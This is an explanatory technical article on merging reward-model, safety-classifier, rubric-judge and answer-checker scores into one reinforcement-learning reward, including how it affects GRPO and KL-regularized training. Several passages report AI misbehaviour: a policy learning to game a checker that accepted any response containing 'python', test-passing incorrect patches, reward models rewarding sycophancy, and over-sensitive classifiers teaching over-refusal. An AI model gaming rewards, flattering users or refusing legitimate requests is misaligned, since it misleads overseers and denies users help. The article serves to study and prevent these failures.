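# Combining reward models, safety classifiers and rubric judges into one training signal

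## The scores, the policy and the four design choices

Developers of large language models usually finish training with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and the training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In this role the model is called the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

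Developers want a response to be useful, to avoid helping anyone hurt people, and to contain the right answer if the prompt has one. One scoring procedure rarely covers everything they want, so they score responses with several tools at once. The training algorithm needs one number per response (or, in some methods, one label that marks the better of two responses), so developers must choose a combination rule, the function that turns several scores into one reward. This choice is hard because the scores differ in scale, in meaning and in how they go wrong.

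### Four sources and the numbers they return

A reward model learns from comparisons. People, or another AI system, look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the winner the higher score. The usual basis is the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which takes this form in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025):

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

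Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and $P$ is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the response the judge chose and $y_r$ the one the judge rejected. A one-point difference in score corresponds to a 73% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring response, and a five-point difference to a 99.3% chance.

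These scores have no upper or lower bound, and only the differences between them matter. Adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 2.0 on its own does not show whether a response is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that such a score must be calibrated into a probability before it can be used as a safety threshold or to decide where to send a prompt.

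Reward models tend to err by rewarding surface features that happened to correlate with quality in the training comparisons. Length is the best-known example, and models now err toward short answers as well as long ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and had a language model pad the correct ones from about 171 words to about 477. An unbiased reward model should pick the correct solution equally often with and without the padding. An older model favored the padded versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, had overcorrected and sometimes scored a short incorrect solution above a long correct one.

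The other familiar failure is rewarding flattery. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model already scored the right answer highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models then favored agreeing with the user's mistake in about 24% to 63% of cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that, for many prompts containing a misconception, public reward models gave a higher average score to 64 agreeing responses than to 64 corrective ones. Reward models can also penalize admissions of uncertainty. When a correct answer opened with one, Fein and colleagues saw accuracy fall by 22.6% on average.

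A safety classifier, or guard model, estimates the probability that a request or response is unsafe under some content policy. In the Llama Guard family, the classifier's first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is that token's probability. *TWGuard* (2026) follows the same protocol. The probability of "safe", which is one minus the probability of "unsafe", is more convenient in a reward because higher values are better.

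Acting on a classifier's probability requires a threshold, such as flagging every text with more than a 50% chance of being unsafe. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision, because more harmless texts get flagged too. One result in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the threshold matters. On a set of prompt-response pairs, the small classifier ShieldGemma 2B ranked the texts well, scoring 90.9 out of 100 on a measure that averages over all thresholds, but it scored 26.2 on F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) because the fixed threshold of 0.5 was in the wrong place.

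Safety classifiers can miss harmful content or flag harmless content, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Lek and colleagues ran 13 classifiers on harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard, among the best on mixed benchmarks, labeled only 77% of these prompts correctly. Llama Guard 3 labeled about 95% correctly but trailed WildGuard by almost seven points of F1 on the mixed benchmarks. Training a policy against an over-sensitive classifier can teach it to over-refuse, that is, to decline requests that deserve an answer.

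The probabilities themselves can be unreliable. Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe texts best in that comparison, yet the gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy averaged about 14 percentage points. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which 99.8% of the scores from a classifier that reasons before its verdict were zero or one. With false alarms limited to 1%, that classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall. A developer who adds scores like these to a reward is in effect adding a binary label.

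A rubric judge is a language model that checks a response against written criteria, one verdict per criterion. The score is the weighted share of criteria met. In the notation of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls 0.9 (with each pitfall phrased so that avoiding it earns the credit). Take a rubric with one criterion of each type. A response that misses only the important criterion scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. A response that misses only the essential one still scores 0.66, and this is the weakness that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) targets: under a sum, easy criteria can pay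 for a critical one. There is also an implicit version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10.

A common problem with rubric judges is that they can answer the same question differently on a second run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes this random instability from systematic bias, sensitivity to prompt wording and temperature, and disagreement between judges. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that, on identical infrastructure, about 0.2% of verdicts flipped for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a more capable model is not automatically a steadier judge. In a spot check for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge called Luna gave consistent verdicts on 71 of 82 items. Another judge in that paper, Jev, returns a probability with each verdict. On one test panel, its verdicts changed only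 on items where that probability was close to 0.5, which made the instability predictable.

Even a small rate of flipped verdicts can change how responses rank. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 judged the same responses three times. Any two runs agreed on about 95% of individual verdicts, and on about 89% for criteria that some responses met and others failed. But among pairs of responses with different rubric scores, the order held across the runs only about 71% of the time, which matters more for training than the 95%. Responses to the same prompt often differ on just one or two criteria, so a single flipped verdict can reverse their order.

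A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the code against unit tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Gunjal and colleagues treat it as a rubric with a single criterion. The check takes little compute, needs no human labels, and is considered hard to fool.

Answer checkers and unit tests only partly deserve their reputation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such checks and found that they both reject correct work and accept incorrect work. Answer checkers' errors are mostly rejections of correct answers in an unexpected format. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Unit tests' errors are mostly acceptances of wrong programs. One automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench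 Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Wrong programs can also pass without any trickery. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that those that pass thin test suites can read as honest attempts.

A check's error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to cause the errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers flipped the reward on 40% of questions and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, against 76% with clean rewards. In another, on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". The policy learned to exploit this, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it should measure stays flat or falls. All four sources are vulnerable to it, and combining them is partly meant to let one source catch what another misses.

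### How a reward changes the policy

Reinforcement learning on a reward alone would push the policy toward whatever scores highest, loopholes included. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

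$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward of responses from the policy $\pi_\theta$. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the policy from before this stage. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from the reference model to increase its reward. The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward, but it restrains the policy in the same way when the reward is good.

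The algorithm uses the advantage rather than the raw reward. The advantage is a response's reward minus the reward expected for its prompt. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how strong the change is. Subtracting the expected reward accounts for differences in difficulty between prompts, since a reward of 0.6 may be high for one prompt and low for another.

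The two dominant algorithms estimate the expected reward differently. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come at each point in the response. In its simplest form, the advantage at token $t$ is the return that followed minus that prediction, $A_t = \hat{R}_t - V_t$, so different tokens of one response can get different advantages. The second network increases memory use. Wang and colleagues count four models that PPO has to hold at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value function.

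Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value function. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and uses the group as its own yardstick:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage, whether it was essential to the argument or filler. *FIPO* (2026) stresses that this differs from PPO. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the training loss, so the penalty doesn't affect the comparison within the group.

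Three properties of this formula matter for combined rewards. First, adding a constant to all the rewards in a group changes nothing, which suits Bradley-Terry scores because their zero point is arbitrary. Second, if all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt; *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that this holds however many of the responses were wrong. Third, dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the gaps between rewards, so only their relative sizes matter. Suppose seven of eight responses have the same rubric score and one unstable verdict lifts the eighth by 0.05. The eighth gets an advantage of about 2.65, the same as it would get for a lead of 0.5. GRPO therefore turns a near-tie into a full-sized update, so the judge instability that Yazdani and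 colleagues measured still affects training when the scores are close.

### Four choices and one example

Turning the separate scores into a single reward involves four design choices. A developer can combine these choices in almost any way, and leaving one out is also a choice.

Normalizing means rescaling scores from different sources so that it makes sense to add or compare them. This can be done by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, or by mapping an unbounded score to the range from 0 to 1.

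Weighting a score means multiplying it by a number that expresses how much it should count. A source's effective weight is this stated weight times the spread of its scores, so a source that gives every response nearly the same score has little influence at any ordinary weight.

A gate counts one score only if another passes a threshold. For example, a response might get credit for helpfulness only when the safety classifier's probability of "safe" is above some level. The strictest gate is a veto, which sets the whole reward to zero, or to a fixed minimum, when one criterion fails. Gates bring back the trade-off between precision and recall, because each false alarm removes the credit for a good response.

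Routing determines which sources score a response, based on the kind of prompt. An arithmetic problem can go to an answer checker and a request for a poem to a reward model, while a request about weapons can also go to a safety classifier. Routing requires sorting the prompts first, which can introduce errors.

An invented example illustrates these choices. A user asks which household cleaners must not be mixed, and why. The question is legitimate and the answer prevents accidents, but the same chemistry could help someone who wants to cause harm. No answer key exists, so only three of the four sources apply. The policy produces four responses, and the simplest combination rule adds up each response's three scores.

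| Response | Reward model | Probability safe | Rubric share | Raw sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full, careful answer | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 3.70 |
| B: full answer that adds harmful instructions | 3.0 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 3.70 |
| C: flat refusal | −3.0 | 0.99 | 0.2 | −1.81 |
| D: vague answer | 0.0 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 1.35 |

Each score is reasonable enough on its own. The classifier gives B a 90% probability of being unsafe, and the rubric judge scores A above B. Only the reward model ranks B first, which is plausible because it learned from preferences between answers and may reward B for its extra detail. Yet the unsafe answer ties with the good one, because B's one-point lead on the reward model's wider scale exactly cancels the 0.8 it loses on safety and the 0.2 it loses on the rubric.

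GRPO would carry the tie into the policy update. The group mean is 1.735 and the standard deviation is about 2.26, so A and B both get an advantage of +0.87, D gets −0.17 and the refusal gets −1.57. The update would therefore encourage the harmful answer as much as the careful one, and would most strongly discourage the refusal, which the classifier rated safest.

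## Why scores on different scales cannot simply be added

The careful answer and the harmful one tied because the sum combined scores with different zero points and spreads. An arbitrary zero point does no harm in a plain sum, but unequal spreads distort it. With a threshold or a product, the zero point alone can cause errors.

### The zero point can change with every prompt

Bradley-Terry training compares only responses to the same prompt. As Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, one can therefore add any function of the prompt, $C(x)$, to its scores without changing how well it fits the data:

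$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+C(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+C(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The offset could be +10 for a question about cleaning products and −4 for a request for a poem. One network scores all prompts, so the offsets are unlikely to be random, but the comparisons do not determine them. *ResponseRank* (2025) extends the point to whole domains. If annotators compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with a program, the data give no basis for ranking a program above a poem.

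In a weighted sum, the offset adds the same amount to every response to a prompt, so it drops out of GRPO's advantages. It also cancels in the KL-penalized objective, whatever the algorithm. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the policy that maximizes this objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

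$R$ is the combined reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An offset multiplies the exponential and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. A change of scale does not cancel, because the policy depends on the ratio of $R$ to $\beta$. Doubling all the scores on one prompt has the same effect as halving the KL penalty there.

Multiplying scores can produce a ranking that changes when a constant is added to every reward-model score. If a developer multiplies each reward-model score in the cleaning-products example by the probability of "safe", the careful answer A gets 1.8, the harmful answer B 0.3, the vague answer D 0, and the refusal C −2.97, which is a sensible order. Subtracting 4 from all four reward-model scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged, but the products become −1.8 for A, −0.1 for B, −3.8 for D and −6.93 for C. The harmful answer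 now ranks first, because multiplying a negative score by a small probability brings it closer to zero. The shift also breaks a fixed threshold, since a rule that accepts reward-model scores above 1 passes A and B before the shift and nothing after it. The plain sum drops by 4 for every response, so its ranking stays the same.

Standardizing over a whole corpus reintroduces the offset through the standard deviation. The variance of the scores across many prompts is the average variance within a prompt plus the variance of the prompts' means, which include the offsets. If the typical spread within a prompt is 2.29 and the prompts' means have a standard deviation of 4, the overall spread is $\sqrt{2.29^2+4^2}$, or 4.61. Dividing by 4.61 instead of 2.29 roughly halves the reward model's influence on every prompt, even though its preferences have not changed.

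One remedy is to subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues did this before applying a log-sigmoid, a non-linear transformation that would otherwise be sensitive to the offset. Their reference for harmlessness was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled responses. With the refusal as the reference, the example's scores become 5 for A, 6 for B, 3 for D and 0 for C, whatever the offset. However, the developer has to score extra responses, and the zero point depends on the choice of reference.

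### Effective weight

Once the offset has canceled, the spread of each source's scores determines how much that source counts. The effective weight of source $k$ is $w_k\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of its scores over the responses being compared. In the example, all stated weights are 1 and the spreads are about 2.29 for the reward model, 0.37 for the classifier and 0.22 for the rubric. The reward model therefore counts about six times as much as the classifier and ten times as much as the rubric. Stated weights of 1, 6.2 and 10.2 would make the effective weights equal, but only on this prompt, because the spreads change from prompt to prompt and the classifier's scores might barely vary on a request for a limerick.

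Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how adding scores on different scales affects GRPO's advantages when groups are very large. If the sources are uncorrelated, the correlation between a source and the advantage is that source's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two such sources with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first source has little influence on training.

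Real sources are correlated, and then spread alone does not settle the matter. Psychometricians use "effective weight" for a related quantity, which Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) describe in *Ratings and rankings*, a study of composite scores such as university league tables. It is the source's share of the total's variance:

$$s_k=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_k r_k,\,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

The shares add up to 100%, but a share can be negative. In the example, they are about 100% for the reward model, 9% for the rubric and −9% for the classifier. The classifier's share is negative because responses with higher safety scores tended to have lower totals. The correlation between the safety score and the advantage is −0.57, so on this prompt the raw sum trains the policy away from responses the classifier rates as safe.

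Giving the scores the same range solves only part of the problem. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides a judge's 0-to-10 rating by 10 so that it does not outweigh a rubric score and a code check that run from 0 to 1. This removes the worst mismatch, but the classifier and the rubric in the example already share the range from 0 to 1, and one still varies about 1.6 times as much as the other.

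### Ways to put scores on a common scale

The usual normalizer is the z-score:

$$z_k(x,y)=\frac{r_k(x,y)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\varepsilon}$$

This is the operation in GRPO's advantage formula, applied to one source at a time and with the small constant $\varepsilon$ written out. Z-scores work best when the scores are roughly symmetric, because a long tail inflates $\sigma_k$ and squeezes the ordinary scores together. *CARE What Fails* (2025) gives a more robust variant that replaces the mean with a trimmed mean and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation. Stated weights have to be applied after this step, because multiplying a safety score by 5 and then z-scoring it gives practically the same numbers as z-scoring the original score.

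Normalized scores depend on which responses are used to compute the mean and standard deviation. A developer can compute them once, over a **reference set** such as several thousand responses from the starting policy. A given response then keeps the same score throughout training. However, this assumes that later responses resemble the early ones, even though training is meant to change them. The per-prompt offsets also increase the standard deviation by which scores are divided.

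Normalizing with statistics from the current batch adjusts as the policy changes, but the same response can get a different normalized score one step later. Differences between prompts' average scores still inflate the divisor unless the developer first subtracts each prompt's own mean. With that correction, a batch-wide divisor usefully keeps advantages small for prompts whose responses score almost the same.

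Z-scores computed within the group of responses to one prompt remove the offset exactly, but they lose the size of the differences, as GRPO's advantages do. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, only the sign of the difference is left.

How much harm this does depends on the kind of score. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with eight responses and rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation varies by at most a factor of 1.51 among groups whose rewards are not all equal. Fractional rewards, such as the share of rubric items met, have no such limit. In the paper's experiments, the policy recommended films, and one version of the reward was the share of Reddit users who had named the film. A film named by one user out of 40 could earn the same advantage as a film named by all 40. One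 training run with this reward diverged, but another, with controls on length, trained normally, so the paper treats the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

**Min-max** scaling maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$m_k=\frac{r_k-r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max}-r_k^{\min}}$$

Min-max scaling suits scores with natural limits. Reward model scores have no such limits, so the minimum and maximum have to come from the observed responses, and a single outlier can shrink the differences between all the other scores. If the refusal in the example had scored −30 instead of −3, the scaled gap between the careful answer and the vague one would shrink from 0.33 to 0.06.

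**Ranks** discard the scores and keep the order. A finer version uses the fraction of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher:

$$q_k(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_k(x,y')\le r_k(x,y)\big]$$

One way to put scores on a common scale is to replace each with its quantile among the reference policy's scores for the same prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that no increasing transformation of the reward changes this quantile, so using it removes differences in both offset and scale. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) adds that, for continuous rewards, the reference policy's quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of raw scores. However, the developer has to sample and score many reference responses per prompt, and the quantile can barely rise further once the policy's responses outscore nearly all of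 them. Pairwise judging gives a similar score without any raw numbers. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) have a judge compare each response with the others in its group on one criterion at a time, then take a weighted average of the win rates.

**Logit followed by whitening** is for probabilities. The logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, and whitening here means taking z-scores of the result. Meta's recipe for Llama 2 includes both steps. The logit magnifies differences near 0 and 1, so it is suitable only if those differences are meaningful. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65, while going from 0.50 to 0.54 adds only 0.16. If a classifier returns almost only zeros and ones, the developer has to clip the scores to avoid infinities, and the result then depends largely on the clipping point.

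The table below applies each method within the example's group of four and adds the three normalized scores with equal weights. The last column uses the logit for the classifier only.

| Response | Raw sum | Z-scores | Min-max | Ranks (4 = best) | Logit for classifier, then z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful answer | 3.70 | 2.44 | 2.73 | 9 | 2.12 |
| B: harmful answer | 3.70 | −0.19 | 1.67 | 8 | −0.09 |
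| C: refusal | −1.81 | −2.18 | 1.00 | 6 | −1.79 |
| D: vague answer | 1.35 | −0.08 | 1.79 | 7 | −0.24 |

Every method breaks the tie in favor of the careful answer. With z-scores, the harmful answer's GRPO advantage falls from +0.87 to −0.11. The methods differ on whether the harmful answer scores above the vague one. It does with ranks, because they count the drop in safety from 0.90 to 0.10 as a single place. It also does with the logit, which gives the refusal much of the credit for safety and leaves less for the vague answer. The refusal comes last under every method, so training on this prompt would still discourage refusals more than harmful answers.

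Jung, Rho and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation*, compared several of these methods. They generated a handful of video clips with sound for each prompt and combined two scores to pick the best. On both datasets and with both search methods, z-scores gave a larger overall improvement than min-max scaling, which gave a larger one than ranks. In one setting the improvements were 32.1% for z-scores, 29.8% for min-max scaling and 29.5% for ranks. This supports keeping magnitudes, but only mildly, because choosing a clip is a much less demanding test of a combined score than training against it for thousands of steps.

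### What equal spread leaves unsolved

Sources with equal spread can still differ widely in importance, because correlated sources reinforce each other in the total. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who rates professors on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights and equal spreads. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and publications correlate with neither, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for teaching and for administration, but 0.23 for publications. Adjusting the weights may not help, because for most of the six real indices they studied, no non-negative weights would have given the sources the importance that the developers stated.

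The cleaning-products example has the same problem. The reward model and the rubric correlate at 0.88, and the classifier correlates negatively with both. After z-scoring, the total correlates at 0.94 with the rubric, 0.72 with the reward model and −0.02 with the classifier. The classifier's correlation with the raw sum was −0.57, so z-scoring helps, but the safety score still has almost no overall relationship with the total, even though it nominally has a third of the weight.

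Equalizing the spread can also amplify noise. Suppose the prompt asks for a limerick about a cat and the classifier's probabilities of "safe" are 0.994, 0.993, 0.991 and 0.992. These differences are negligible in a raw sum, but within-group z-scoring turns the probabilities into 1.34, 0.45, −1.34 and −0.45, the same values that the rubric's 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 became in the earlier example. The classifier's scores now count as much as any other source's, even though the differences between them carry no useful information about the limericks. A larger constant in the denominator prevents this. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, the 1.34 shrinks to 0.03.

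A source can also be allowed to abstain. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) asked Llama 3 70B whether responses followed particular safety rules. When a rule had nothing to do with the conversation, such as a rule on animal protection applied to a question about cybercrime, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" fluctuated. Adding a third option, "irrelevant", solved the problem.

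### Calibrating a probability and rescaling it

Calibration, unlike rescaling, makes a probability match reality, so that of all the texts a classifier rates 90% likely to be safe, nine in ten are safe. The standard measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

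*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration error of nine safety classifiers on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average error was 14.4% for judging prompts and 11.4% for judging responses, and several of the classifiers gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Even a classifier with a high F1 could be poorly calibrated. On prompts built to get around safety training, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% but had a calibration error of 34.9%.

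A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logit by a constant $T$ fitted on labeled examples. Of the methods Liu and colleagues tried, temperature scaling worked better for responses, while a correction that needs no labeled validation set worked better for prompts. With $T=2$, the careful answer's probability of "safe" falls from 0.90 to 0.75, and the harmful answer's rises from 0.10 to 0.25. If a rule requires at least 0.80, the careful answer passes before the correction and fails after it. If the developer then converts the corrected probabilities back to logits and whitens them, the correction has no effect, because whitening divides out any constant factor.

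Rescaling a calibrated probability destroys its meaning. If four dangerous responses had probabilities of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 of being safe, the first would get a within-group z-score of 1.34, higher than the careful answer's 0.45 in the cleaning-products example. Converting a reward-model score to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't make it a probability of being good, either. The sigmoid turns the careful answer's 2.0 into 0.88, which is only the chance that a judge would prefer it to a response scoring zero, such as the vague answer. A developer who wants both a safety threshold and a weighted sum therefore needs the classifier's calibrated probability for the threshold and a rescaled version of it for the sum.

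## Sums, products, thresholds and constraints in theory

Once the scores are on a common scale, the combination rule determines whether a high score from one source can make up for a low score from another. A sum allows this at a fixed exchange rate, while a gate can prevent it.

### A weighted sum tilts the starting policy

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ under a KL penalty is an exponential tilt of the starting policy. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, note that this optimum is unique. To see why, rewrite the objective for one prompt:

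$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is zero if $\pi$ equals the tilted policy $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximizer.

If the reward is a weighted sum, the exponential splits into one factor per source:

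$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\prod_k \exp\!\big(w_k\,r_k(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the starting policy in the cleaning-products example gives all four responses the same probability. With every weight and $\beta$ equal to 1, training on the raw sum leads to probabilities of 47.6% for the careful answer, 47.6% for the harmful one, 4.5% for the vague one and 0.2% for the refusal. The first two tie because a factor of 20 from the reward model cancels a factor of 1/20 from the classifier. Doubling the weights or halving $\beta$ raises both to 49.8%, and they stay tied however strongly the policy is optimized for the same sum.

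GRPO is an exception because its advantages don't depend on the overall scale of the rewards, so doubling every weight has no effect. The formula also describes an ideal optimum. Dandapanthula and colleagues treat it as a simplifying assumption about what training achieves.

### Efficient on average

A developer moves between trade-offs by changing the weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines one policy as dominating another if its expected score is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such policies.

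If policies can choose at random, their possible expected scores form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. It has no dents because flipping a coin between two policies gives the average of their expected scores. Every point on the Pareto frontier of such a shape maximizes a weighted sum of the scores for some set of positive weights. Qiu and colleagues use this to prove that weighted sums can reach every Pareto optimal policy.

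The guarantee does not extend to policies that always give the same response to a prompt. Suppose three responses are scored from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and safety: a harmful answer at (1, 0), a refusal at (0, 1) and a cautious partial answer at (0.4, 0.4). With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the partial answer always gets 0.4 and the better of the other two gets at least 0.5, so no weights select the partial answer. A coin flip between the harmful answer and the refusal averages 0.5 on both scores, so it dominates the partial answer in expectation, but it gives half of users the harmful answer.

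Mixtures like this are enough to reach every point on the Pareto front. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for a class of sequential decision problems with $K$ objectives, mixing at most $K$ deterministic policies is enough. The average can therefore be Pareto-efficient even if every response is one-sided.

It can also be hard to control the policy by adjusting the weights. Qiu and colleagues consider two actions with scores of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Equal weights make every mixture of the two equally good, and any other weights make the best policy always choose one action. With a KL penalty, the tilted policy's probabilities change gradually with the weights instead of jumping.

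With a nonlinear rule such as a product, combining the average scores can give a different result from averaging the combined scores, a distinction that *gTLO* (2022) draws for reinforcement learning in general. Multiplying the coin flip's average scores gives 0.25, which beats the partial answer's 0.16. Multiplying the scores of each response before averaging gives the coin flip 0, so the partial answer wins. Language model training usually scores each response separately, so a nonlinear rule can favor balanced responses in a way that no weighted sum can.

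### Turning addition into a logical AND

Wang and colleagues derived a nonlinear rule from an explicit goal, which is that the policy should produce responses that are good in every respect. They start with one property. Let $G=1$ mean that a response is good. By Bayes' rule, sampling only good responses means multiplying each response's starting probability by its probability of being good. They allow this adjustment to be stronger or weaker:

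$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(G=1\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

KL-regularized training on a reward $u$ multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(u/\beta)$, before normalization. Conditioning the starting model on the response being good ($G=1$) multiplies it by $p(G=1\mid x,y)$ instead. When $\beta=1$, the two match if $u=\log p(G=1\mid x,y)$, so the right reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good.

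A Bradley-Terry model gives only the probability that one response beats another, so Wang and colleagues call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a reference response with score $r^{\text{ref}}$. That probability is $\sigma(r-r^{\text{ref}})$, and the reward becomes

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The log-sigmoid-centered transformation rises almost one for one with the raw score well below the reference and flattens toward zero above it. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With $\beta=1$, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01. A reward model can hardly measure the difference between these responses, and a user would hardly notice it, so the smaller change is more sensible.

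For several properties, the goal is that all of them hold. If the judgments are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$u(x,y)=\sum_k\log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Suppose one response has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores are log-odds, and both pairs add up to about 4.39, so training on the raw sum leaves the ratio of the two responses' probabilities unchanged. Training on the sum of the transformed scores multiplies that ratio by $0.81/0.4455$, or about 1.8, in favor of the balanced response.

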